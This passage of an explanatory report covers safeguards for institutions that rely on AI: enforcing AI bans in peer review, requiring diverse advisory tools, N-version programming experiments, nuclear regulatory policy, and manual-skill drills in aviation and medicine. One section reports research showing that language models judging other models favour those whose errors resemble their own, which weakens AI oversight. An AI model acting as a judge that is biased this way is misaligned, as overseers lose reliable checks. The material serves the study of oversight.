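Harsh penalties make up for weak detection less well than the arithmetic suggests, because some reviewers are more likely to be caught than others. A reviewer who pastes in marked text may face an 80% chance of detection, while one who asks an AI for its opinion and writes her own review faces almost none. A larger penalty gives the first reviewer a stronger reason to switch to the second method. Criminologists have also generally found that the likelihood of punishment deters people more than its severity.

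Severe penalties can also harm people who did nothing wrong. When ICML rejected a paper because of one author's review, the co-authors lost their chance of acceptance too. For other abuses, such as collusion, the conference warned that it might reject every paper by any author of the offending paper, including authors who didn't know about the abuse (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*). Shared penalties give research groups a reason to supervise their members, but they make each false accusation much more harmful.

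More severe penalties require stronger evidence. Jessica uses a standard rule from decision theory: act on a flag only if the chance that it is right exceeds a/(a + b), where a is the harm of a wrong accusation and b is the harm of ignoring a real breach. If a wrongful dismissal is nine times as bad as a missed breach, the institution needs to be 90% sure. When 10% of people break the rule, a flag from the detector in the earlier example is 89% likely to be right, which is just short of that threshold. For a private conversation, where a needless one might be only half as bad as a missed breach, the threshold is one in three, so even the 41% figure is high enough.

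### When an unenforceable rule is worth having

Many people follow a rule even when nobody can enforce it. In Kim and colleagues' survey, 62% of the reviewers who explained why they had not used AI mentioned the conference's policy. The researchers also randomly assigned either a ban or a permissive rule to reviewers who would accept either. Pangram classified 48% of sampled reviews from the ban group as human-written, compared with 35% from the permissive group. So the ban reduced AI use but fell far short of eliminating it.

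It is less clear whether the ban changed the results. In a separate comparison, the organisers randomly moved some papers from the permissive rule to the conservative one. They accepted 27.0% of the papers they moved and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were almost identical. Reviews under the permissive rule were about 7% longer. These averages can't show whether the ban prevented reviewers from making the same mistakes as an AI, but they suggest its clearest benefit was to authors who didn't want AI involved in judging their work.

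When an institution makes many decisions, partial compliance preserves part of the benefit. In the earlier example, an AI check and an unassisted reviewer together missed 2% of faults, while the same check and an assisted reviewer missed about 3.8%. If 22.5% of the reviewers who are meant to work unassisted secretly use the AI, the average is about 2.4%. An institution can accept that rate if it plans for 2.4% rather than 2%.

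An institution making a one-off decision can't average results over many cases. If a dam's only independent reviewer secretly asked an AI, the institution has no independent review and won't know it. It should pay for a supervised session or use more than one reviewer.

An unenforceable rule can also do harm. Some respondents to the ICML survey argued that such rules "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors". Such harm is most likely where AI saves a lot of time and people compete, because those who obey fall behind. Respondents often blamed their own breaches on heavy workloads and uncertainty about the rule. An institution can address both without having to catch anyone, by giving each reviewer fewer cases and publishing examples of what is allowed.

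## Requiring advisory tools that differ from one another

A ban on AI gives up the accuracy that AI can add, and people can secretly break it. A diversity mandate lets people use AI but requires the advice to come from tools that differ in specified ways. The mandate complements unassisted judgment because it limits how far one tool's errors can spread in work where people use AI anyway. An institution can check much of its own compliance from contracts and software settings.

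One way to comply is to divide the cases among tools. Suppose a benefits agency sends half its renewals to one tool and half to another, and each tool has a 5% chance of developing a serious fault in a given year. If the faults are unrelated, the chance that every claimant faces a faulty tool falls from 5% to 0.25%, while the chance that at least half of them do rises from 5% to 9.75%. Faults therefore become more frequent but less widespread, and the average number of wrong decisions stays the same. The agency can also compare the two tools' rejection rates and investigate any large gap. However, two people in identical circumstances may get different answers.

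Separate institutions can also spread one error if they all buy similar tools. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) simulated a job market in which each firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% would have got no interview anywhere (0.75^20). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got no interview. The job was the same at every firm, so some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to it, but anyone the models misjudged had few other chances.

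### Three tools and a majority vote

The other way to comply is to have several tools judge every case. Suppose three tools each give the wrong yes/no verdict in 10% of cases, and the institution follows the majority. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong in 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%, of cases.

Now suppose half of each tool's errors come from a shared failure, which makes all three wrong in 5% of cases. In the other 95%, each tool errs independently at a rate q. Each tool's overall error rate is still 10%, so 0.05 + 0.95q = 0.1 and q is about 5.3%. The majority is then wrong in about 5.8% of cases (0.05 + 0.95 × (3q²(1 − q) + q³)).

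| | Independent errors | Half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| Majority wrong | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| All three wrong | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Tools give different verdicts | 27% | 14% |

Even with the shared failure, the vote is more accurate than any one tool. But most of the remaining errors occur in cases where the tools agree, so nothing prompts anyone to look again. An arbiter who settled every disagreement correctly would only reduce the error rate from 5.8% to 5.0%. Adding more tools with the same weakness could not bring it below 5%.

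### N-version programming and the Knight–Leveson experiment

Software engineers have worked on this problem since 1978, when Chen and Avizienis proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write a program from the same specification, and a computer runs all N versions on the same input and uses the majority output. Cost was a major obstacle because N versions cost about N times as much as one (Shape of Code, *Reliability via N-version programming?*, 2026).

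The expected benefit was large. If two programs each fail once in 1,000 runs and their failures are independent, both fail in the same run only once in a million. Some advocates argued that the individual versions could therefore be less reliable than usual, and one suggested buying them by mail order from hobbyists.

In a 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write the same program without discussing it with each other. The program, for a simple anti-missile system, reads radar data, checks 15 mostly geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a common set might have removed the same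 faults from all the versions. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on a million random inputs and compared the 241 results that each produced per input with those of a carefully checked reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, and the worst failed on just under 1%. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs.

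To find out how many joint failures chance would produce, Knight and Leveson used each program's own failure rate. If the rates are p1, p2 and so on, and failures are independent, the chance that no program fails on an input is:

P0 = (1 − p1)(1 − p2)…(1 − p27)

They calculated the chance that exactly one fails, P1, in the same way. The chance that two or more fail is then P = 1 − P0 − P1, which comes to about 126 joint failures in a million inputs. The observed number, K, was ten times as high. They measured the gap in standard deviations, with n as the number of inputs:

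z = (K − nP)/√(nP(1 − P)) = 100.51

A value of 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

The joint failures came largely from the difficulty of the problem. The students named surprisingly similar parts as the hardest. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of 0° or 180° but not both. The common faults turned up at both universities, so having studied at the same one doesn't explain the overlap. The student with the most experience of such systems also made several of the common mistakes.

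### Why independent teams fail together

A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains such results without assuming that the teams influence each other. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen team's program fails on input x. Two teams that work separately both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance of a joint failure is:

mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

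The first term is the joint failure rate if programs fail independently. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so any difference in difficulty adds joint failures. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, half of all teams' programs fail on each of those, and none fail on the rest. Each program then fails on an average of 0.5% of inputs, so two programs failing independently would both fail on 0.0025%. They actually both fail on 1% × 0.5², or 0.25%, which is 100 times as high.

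Littlewood and Miller replied that the teams need not use the same method. If methods A and B make different inputs hard, they have separate difficulty functions, θA and θB, and the chance of a joint failure becomes:

mean of θA·θB = (mean of θA)(mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

A covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. If method B in the example fails on a different 1% of inputs, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently. If the two methods share half of their hard inputs, joint failures fall only from 0.25% to 0.125%. Forcing teams to work differently therefore helps to the extent that it changes which cases are hard, and someone has to measure whether it does.

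Avizienis and some of his former students, who supported N-version programming, said that Knight and Leveson had used a "casual programming process" and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults. They pointed to their own experiment, in which identical faults were rare.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that a voter compares programs' outputs, not their faults. Two programs can have quite different faults and still fail on the same input. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined how this happened in the Knight and Leveson experiment. The critics had not published a test of whether failures coincided. A later NASA project, in which one of the critics took part, ran such a test on 20 programs written by a method closely related to the critics' own. It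 also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson had the better evidence on the narrow question of whether failures were independent. But they never said that voting was useless, and it helped in their experiment. A single program failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 0.004% for groups of three, about a 17-fold improvement. If failures had been independent, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

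*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI in place of students. It used 23 models in five agent systems, each writing in three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the acceptance test. At least two programs failed on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs made the same mistake of calculating the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. There were 158 pairs of programs from different agent systems in which both programs sometimes failed, and in 87 of these pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs.

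Majority voting among three programs protected against one poor program much better than against a mistake that many programs made. Voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million, mostly by outvoting one very bad program that had failed 10,469 times. The worst group of three failed on 419 inputs, hardly fewer than many of the faulty programs did alone.

### Do language models make the same mistakes?

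Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and 349 models on 12,032 questions from another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second, compared with 33% and 13% if they had chosen at random. On the second leaderboard, pairs from the same company matched about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and pairs with the same basic architecture about 8 points more often. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

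These figures describe which wrong answer two models give when both are wrong, not how often that happens. For yes/no verdicts, only the frequency matters, because two wrong verdicts are always the same.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with a score that removes agreement due to accuracy alone:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement)

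Two models that each answer 90% of yes/no questions correctly will agree on 82% of them even if their errors are unrelated (0.9² + 0.1²). If they agree on 91%, their similarity score is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full score also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar in the more accurate groups, and harder questions explained little of the increase. In a separate test, nine models judged the answers of 39 others and gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The correlation between score and similarity averaged 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for it. Using a different company's model as the judge may therefore not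 remove models' bias towards their own answers.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) points the same way for newer models. GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better of two responses 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 among five small open models. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent.

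This suggests that more capable models make more similar errors, but it doesn't show that newer models do so because they are new. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found that answers to simple open questions became more conventional over successive releases from six developers. Among models of similar size, the trend was weaker and could have been due to chance. The study also measured which answers models prefer, not whether those answers were wrong.

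With a correlation of this size, a panel of models provides much less information than its number of members suggests. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they provide about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Their average error correlation was 0.39, which made them equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. On a second set of questions, the best member was more accurate than the panel by 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong 9% of the time.

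Buying advisory tools from different companies helps surprisingly little. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) compares error correlations within and across model families. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) does the same for 15 open models, but uses simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity.

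| Average error correlation | Same family or company | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, hard questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Hossain and colleagues, leading models | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, one type of classifier | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Even the largest of these differences had little practical effect. In Gorbett and colleagues' test, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for two models from different families. With another type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse.

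People seem to differ from one another much more than AI models do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The comparison covers older models and only one kind of task, but it supports adding an unassisted person before adding a third or fourth model.

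### What the US nuclear regulator accepts

A nuclear reactor's safety system usually has several redundant channels, so that one can fail without harm. If all the channels run the same software, they share any defect in its design. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has had a policy on such common-cause failures in digital systems since 1993. The industry came to think the policy relied too much on diversity. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Digital Instrumentation and Control Common Cause Failure Policy Considerations* argued that the concerns behind the policy had been addressed. In 2022 the NRC's staff asked for more flexibility, including the option of no diverse automatic backup (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*).

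The Commission agreed in May 2023, with changes. Under the NRC's *Expanded Policy for Staff Review of Applications Involving Digital I&C Systems*, an applicant must look for common-cause failures, analyse each one, and show either that it can reasonably prevent the failure or limit its effects, or that the risk is not significant. If the risk is significant and other measures are inadequate, the applicant must provide a diverse backup. The backup may do a different job from the system it backs up, and it may be a person operating a control by hand, if there is time.

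The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the guide its reviewers use, sets out what an applicant may offer instead of diversity:

- tests of every possible combination and sequence of inputs, which only simple systems allow;
- another technical safeguard with a documented justification, such as a separate timer that puts equipment into a safe state;
- for less important systems, an argument from design, development quality and operating experience that failure is sufficiently unlikely;
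- an analysis showing that the plant would stay within its safety limits even if the failure happened.

Nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. For an institution that uses AI, the best option is often to make sure it can reverse wrong decisions. An agency that can reverse every wrong decision within a week may not need a second tool.

The guide counts parts as diverse only if each can do the job alone and they share no power supply, memory or maintenance tool whose failure could disable them all. A published method scores how diverse a system is, but the guide warns reviewers not to rely on the score alone because nobody has benchmarked it.

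The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires a nuclear plant's control room to have displays and manual controls that are independent of the digital system, regardless of the applicant's other safeguards, unless the applicant proposes something equally safe. The NRC thus allows alternatives to a second automatic system more readily than it allows a plant to do without a human fallback. An institution that bought three AI tools and dropped its unassisted reviewers would reverse that priority, since it would have several automated systems and no human fallback.

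### Which differences to require

A rule that requires two different advisory tools has to specify how they must differ. Otherwise, two tools with different names but the same weaknesses would satisfy it.

| Required difference | What it can achieve | Can the institution check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Protects against one company's outage or policy change; reduces shared errors only a little | Yes, from the contract |
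| Base model | Rules out one model sold under two brands | Only if the supplier discloses it |
| Training data | May remove errors learned from the same source | Rarely, because developers publish little about it |
| Method | Can change which cases are hard | Usually |
| Evidence | Can expose errors in the file itself | Yes |

The second row matters because tools sold under different brands may share an underlying model. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two. A rule should require suppliers to name the underlying model and report any change to it.

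Differences in method and evidence are the most promising, for the reason Littlewood and Miller gave. A benefits agency could have a language model read a claimant's letters while an ordinary program calculates entitlement from payroll records. The program can't misread the letters because it doesn't use them, and the language model's tendencies don't affect the calculation. Both may still be wrong if they rely on the same mistyped date of birth.

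The tools should also share as few inputs as possible, including AI-written summaries and instructions. In Ron and colleagues' experiment, an ambiguity in the specification given to every agent caused some of the failures. An institution can have two people write the instructions separately, then compare the two versions before use to find where the rules are unclear.

### Testing for shared errors

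An institution can plant faults to test whether its tools make the same errors, as it does to test its reviewers, rather than count how many brands it uses. Suppose tool A misses 40 of 400 faults and tool B misses 60. If their misses were unrelated, both tools would miss about six of the same faults, and B would catch the other 34 that A missed. If instead they both miss the same 30, B catches only ten of A's 40 misses. A mandate could require the second tool to catch at least half of the faults that the first one misses, which B would fail to do in the second case.

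With three or more tools, the institution should also count the cases that all of them get wrong. Chen proves that correlations between pairs of tools can't determine this number. In his test of 67 models from 21 providers, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no method of voting or choosing among their answers could have exceeded 94.8% accuracy. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted about 2%, less than half the observed rate, though the observed rate is a rough estimate because it rests on only 17 failures.

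Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial check for shared errors when nobody knows the right answer. The institution asks each tool about a claim and its opposite in separate sessions, for example whether a payment came before a loan and whether it came after. If both tools answer yes to both questions, they have made a shared error. The rate of these contradictions is only a minimum for the rate of shared errors, because two tools that confidently give the same wrong date don't contradict themselves. A low rate therefore doesn't prove the tools are safe, especially if their training makes their answers consistent.

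The institution needs to repeat these tests whenever a supplier changes a model. Two tools that failed on different cases last year may now fail on the same ones, particularly if both have become more accurate.

### What a second tool costs

The fee is often the smallest burden of adding a supplier. Each extra supplier receives confidential files, staff have to learn another system, and someone must deal with disagreements between the tools. Truly independent tools disagree more often, nearly twice as often in the three-tool example.

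It is tempting to choose a weaker second tool because its errors are more independent. Hossain and colleagues' figures show the trade-off. A leading model in their test was wrong about 8% of the time and a small open model about 34%, and their errors had a correlation of only 0.07. Using the formula for two reviewers' joint misses, an institution could expect roughly these results when it adds a second tool to a leading model:

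| Second tool | Both tools wrong | Tools give different verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Another leading model | 4.8% | 6% |
| A small open model | 3.6% | 35% |

The weaker tool exposes more of the first tool's errors, but someone has to examine more than five times as many disagreements. That could be worthwhile for a few very serious decisions, but it would overwhelm an office that handles thousands.

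Voting makes weak tools more dangerous because they can outvote a good one. Suppose one tool is wrong in 5% of cases and two others in 20%, all independently. The majority is wrong in 5.6% of cases, so the best tool alone would do better. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the three leading models reached 93.3% accuracy by majority vote, but a panel of 11 that included the five small models reached only 91.5%. On a second set of questions, about safety, the mixed panel did better, 71.3% to 68.0%. An institution can't assume either result, so it should test the vote on its own cases.

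### Who resolves a disagreement

The rule should specify in advance what happens when the tools give different answers. Otherwise an official can pick the answer she prefers, or keep trying other tools until one gives it. The software should log every answer, including those she didn't use.

When tools disagree and a safe default exists, the institution can apply it automatically. Knight and Leveson describe a railway system around Gothenburg, Sweden, in which two programs controlled the signals, and the lights turned red if their results differed. On the Airbus A310, the system that moved the wing flaps disconnected itself if its two programs disagreed by more than a set amount, and backup procedures allowed the crew to land safely. A benefits agency whose tools disagree could keep paying a claimant until someone resolves the disagreement. This works only if disagreements are rare enough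 that the default doesn't become the normal outcome.

Many decisions have no safe default, such as when a patient may suffer from either treatment or delay. A person then has to examine the evidence before seeing the tools' answers and make the decision, as an arbiter does in a second review. For low-stakes cases, a majority vote among the tools is a reasonable substitute if they are about equally accurate and tests have shown that they fail on different cases.

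When all the tools make the same error, they don't disagree, so the institution should also send a random sample of unanimous verdicts to a reviewer who works without AI. Kohli's panel was wrong in 9% of its unanimous verdicts. At that rate, a sample of 50 would almost certainly include at least one error, though the reviewer would still have to recognise it.

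## Practising the work without the tool

An unassisted reviewer is useful only if she can still recognise errors, and people who use a tool every day may lose that ability. Manual reversion drills, which are scheduled practice sessions without the tool, are meant to preserve it. Airlines have run them for decades, and the World Economic Forum's July article proposes them for office workers too.

### The steps of a drill

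Suppose a benefits agency wants its officers to remain able to find hidden income without the AI that normally flags suspicious payments. The drill has six steps:

1. Name the skill. "Fraud work" is too broad to score, but "find undeclared income in three months of bank statements" is narrow enough.
2. Remove the tool and anything it has left in the file, such as risk labels and summaries. List what officers may still use.
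3. Choose cases with known answers, such as old files that an appeal later settled. Include some sound claims.
4. Score missed faults, false alarms and time separately.
5. Retrain each officer on the kinds of fault they missed, then test them again on new cases.
6. Apply the consequences that managers fixed before the drill.

Managers who choose the consequences after seeing the results will be tempted to explain away a bad one, because acting on it costs money. The agency could decide in advance that an officer who fails twice does no unassisted reviews until retrained. If a third of the office fails, the agency could stop counting unassisted review as a safeguard and send some live cases back to manual work.

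Punishing mistakes made in practice is a poor response because people will then avoid practising. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a safety group for the Americas, urges airlines to dispel pilots' fear that manual flying will get them into trouble. It also recommends that airlines tolerate larger deviations in flight data when pilots are practising.

A drill can have three aims, and each calls for a different exercise.

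| Aim | Who takes part | Cases | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep each person's skill | Anyone who may have to work unassisted | The kinds that person finds hard | Whether retraining worked |
| Test whether the institution can run without the tool | A whole office | A normal day's work | Backlog, delays and what broke |
| Measure decline | As many staff as possible | Random selections from the same pool each time | Accuracy in each period |

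One exercise rarely serves all of these aims. Coaching an officer during a drill helps her learn, but her score then no longer measures what she can do unaided. Even if every officer passes individually, the office may still fail in an outage because nobody can find the paper forms.

Short drills take a modest share of staff time. If 20 officers each spend one day a quarter on drills, that takes 80 working days a year, or slightly under 2% of their time. Preparing and marking the cases takes additional time.

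### Which flying skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. The pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers switched off different systems in turn. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' orders but gave no advice.

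The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival with neither, they left their assigned course only once in 48 assignments. They missed assigned speeds and altitudes more often than with the autopilot, but those differences could be due to chance.

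The pilots did much worse at the mental work. When they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which keeps track of the route, only one completed the test without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

The researchers also disabled the system that warns of instrument failures and introduced three faults. Pilots almost always noticed that something was wrong but often failed to work out what it was. When an altimeter gave false readings, all 16 pilots remarked on it, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who said they practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular training did no better than the others.

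The experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because they hadn't taken the same test before they began using automation. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the flight made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the researchers' suggestion that people keep their skills if they follow what the automation is doing, but 16 pilots are too few to confirm it, and poor navigators may simply be less attentive.

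An overseer's work is more like navigating and finding faults than steering. If these results carry over, a benefits officer should practise spotting that a letter is missing from a file, rather than filling in forms by hand.

The same distinction may affect how often people need to practise. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment in which pilots stopped flying for four months. They kept most of their hand-eye skill, but their mental skills deteriorated significantly. US rules now let pilots go almost two years without flying and still fly alone when they can navigate by sight, but only six months for flight by instruments. An institution could start with a drill every three or four months and adjust the interval based on its own results, since benefits officers may forget at a different rate from pilots.

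### How regulators have encouraged manual flying

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued safety alert 13002, which encouraged airlines to promote manual flying in training and on ordinary flights. The U.S. Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016) reported that the FAA had not determined whether airlines had increased manual flying as a result. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90% of the time but had no industry-wide analysis to confirm it.

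The auditors visited nine airlines. Only two analysed data on how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying in normal conditions. One of the two that discouraged manual flying restricted it to "low-threat" environments, although its managers said their pilots rarely, if ever, flew in such environments.

Official tests didn't reliably measure pilots' unassisted skill, because pilots could use automation in many of them. An examiner told the auditors that most pilots turned on the autopilot "as soon as they can" to avoid making mistakes while being graded. An institution that tests unassisted skill should therefore remove the tool rather than let the person being tested decide whether to use it.

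Later US guidance is more detailed but still mostly voluntary. The FAA's safety alert 17007, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), encourages airlines to let pilots fly whole departures and arrivals by hand, at least periodically. The agency's advisory circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which does not have the force of law, adds that pilots also need to practise the mental side of manual flight.

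Both documents advise against quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The alert is based on 2016 recommendations in *Manual Flight Operations*, from the FAA's Air Carrier Training Aviation Rulemaking Committee. The committee's working group knew of no evidence for a specific target. There is some evidence that practice helps. RASG-PA describes a study of 126 airline pilots in which short-haul pilots, who take off and land more often, flew a manual approach more accurately than long-haul pilots. But the study doesn't establish how much practice is enough, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

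A rule that the FAA published in 2013 requires airline pilots to train to fly by hand in specified situations, such as a stall or a loss of reliable speed readings. Airlines had to comply from 2019. The rule does not cover how much pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights.

European guidance is also voluntary. *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, a bulletin that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) revised in June 2025, notes that airline policies vary widely. Some airlines require full automation except at takeoff and landing, while others encourage pilots to disconnect it whenever possible below a certain altitude. EASA is more cautious than the FAA about practising manual flying with passengers aboard. It wants airlines to assess the conditions carefully and monitor whether pilots fly less precisely.

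There is little sign of stronger US rules. Aviation Daily's *FAA Plans To Build On Flight Path Management Guidance* reported that an FAA official called the circular a first edition that the agency would expand, but the FAA still lists the 2022 version as active. On 23 November 2026, the FAA's *Flight Standards Service* page listed four draft circulars open for comment, and none was about manual flying.

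Pilots may lose some of the manual flying practice they still get. RASG-PA reports that, in flight data from three large airlines, pilots flew manually for an average of less than five minutes per flight. Most manual flying happens at takeoff and landing. *FAA Proposes Criteria for Embraer E195-E2 Automated Takeoff System* (Daleo, 2026) describes conditions the FAA proposed in October 2026 for an automated takeoff system on an Embraer jet, apparently the first such system for commercial passenger jets. If such systems spread, airlines will have to replace the lost takeoff practice in simulators.

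### Colonoscopy before and after AI

Medical researchers have begun to measure whether experts get worse at working without AI once they have used it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI to mark possible growths on the screen during bowel examinations. The centres used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

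Nineteen experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that may become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 unassisted examinations at first and in 22.4% of 648 later, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

If AI caused the drop, the drop may also have made AI look more useful than it was. With AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, better than the 22.4% they found without it in the same period but no better than the 28.4% before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials of such tools may overstate the benefit because the doctors working without AI may have come to depend on it.

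But the study was observational, and other things changed besides AI. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The later patients were also slightly younger, and adenomas are less common in younger people, although the drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The largest drop was at the centre with the highest initial rate (39.7%), which might have fallen anyway. Advanced adenomas are more dangerous, and the average number found per examination hardly changed.

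Other studies have not found the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 13 doctors performed 5,013 examinations before, during and after using AI. After the AI was removed, the inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm about as often as they had at the start, after adjustment for differences between patients. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) found no decline in detection without AI over three years at one centre that had AI in half its examination rooms. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent.

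An institution should therefore test its staff without the tool before introducing it, because it can't measure that baseline later. It shouldn't assume either way whether they will lose skill.

### Running a hospital on paper

When a hospital loses its electronic records, staff quickly find out whether they can work without them. In May 2024, a ransomware attack on Ascension, a large American hospital chain, forced staff at many of its hospitals to work on paper for weeks. US health-data rules require hospitals to have a plan for such emergencies, but gaps in the plan may not show until someone tries to use it.

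In a downtime drill, a ward could switch to paper for four hours while the electronic system keeps running. One nurse would keep access to the system and stop the drill if a patient were at risk, for example if a doctor prescribed a drug the patient was allergic to. The hospital would record how long test results took to reach doctors, how many orders went missing, and how long staff needed to enter the paper notes into the system afterwards.

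Such a drill can expose faults that no test of individual skill would find. For example, the printer for the emergency forms may depend on the network that has failed, or the only list of phone numbers may be stored in the system that is down. The ward should repeat the drill at night or at a weekend, when fewer experienced staff are present.

An institution also needs to know how long it could continue without its AI. Suppose an office receives 200 cases a day and can process 220 with the AI but only 120 without it. A ten-day outage leaves a backlog of 800 cases. Once the AI returns, the office can clear only 20 of these a day, so it needs 40 working days to catch up. If 50 of each day's cases are urgent, the office can still handle those on time during the outage, but only if staff can identify them without the AI.

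### How many cases it takes to measure a decline

Suppose the agency's officers were right in 90% of cases before it introduced the AI, and it wants to know whether their unassisted accuracy has fallen to 80%. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level, the number of cases it must score in each period is about:

n = 7.85 × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)]/(p1 − p2)²

Here p1 and p2 are the accuracy rates before and after, and 7.85 comes from the chosen significance level and chance of detection. With rates of 0.9 and 0.8, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16)/0.01, or about 200.

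A team of six people who each judge ten cases in a yearly drill produces only 60 judged cases, which gives it about a one-in-three chance of detecting the fall. The team could combine results from several years, but reaching 200 cases on each side of the comparison would take more than three years, and by then the staff and the tool would probably have changed.

Individual scores are even less reliable. An officer who is right 80% of the time will score nine or ten in 38% of ten-case drills, and one who is right 90% of the time will score eight or lower in 26%. An officer with a low score should therefore get a second set of cases before anyone concludes that they have lost the skill.

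The Polish researchers had the same problem, and they warn against judging individual doctors from their data. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 820 examinations in each period. The doctors averaged about 42 unassisted examinations each in the three months before AI. At that rate, one doctor would need nearly five years to reach 820 for the first period alone.

A small team can still detect a fall as large as 90% to 60% with only about 30 cases in each period. Several agencies could detect smaller changes by using a shared pool of cases and combining their results, but this would measure their average decline, not the decline at any one agency.

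The cases also have to differ enough from one another. If 20 officers all judge the same ten files, their 200 scores cover only ten cases, and one unusually hard file could lower everyone's result. Harder files in the second year could also look like a loss of skill. To avoid this, the agency can divide its files at random into two sets. Half the officers judge set A in the first year and set B in the second, while the others do the reverse.

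Even a clear fall doesn't prove the AI caused it, because staff may have become busier or less experienced. A comparison with similar staff who don't use the tool would help, ideally with the agency choosing at random who gets the tool first.

### When practice misleads or does harm

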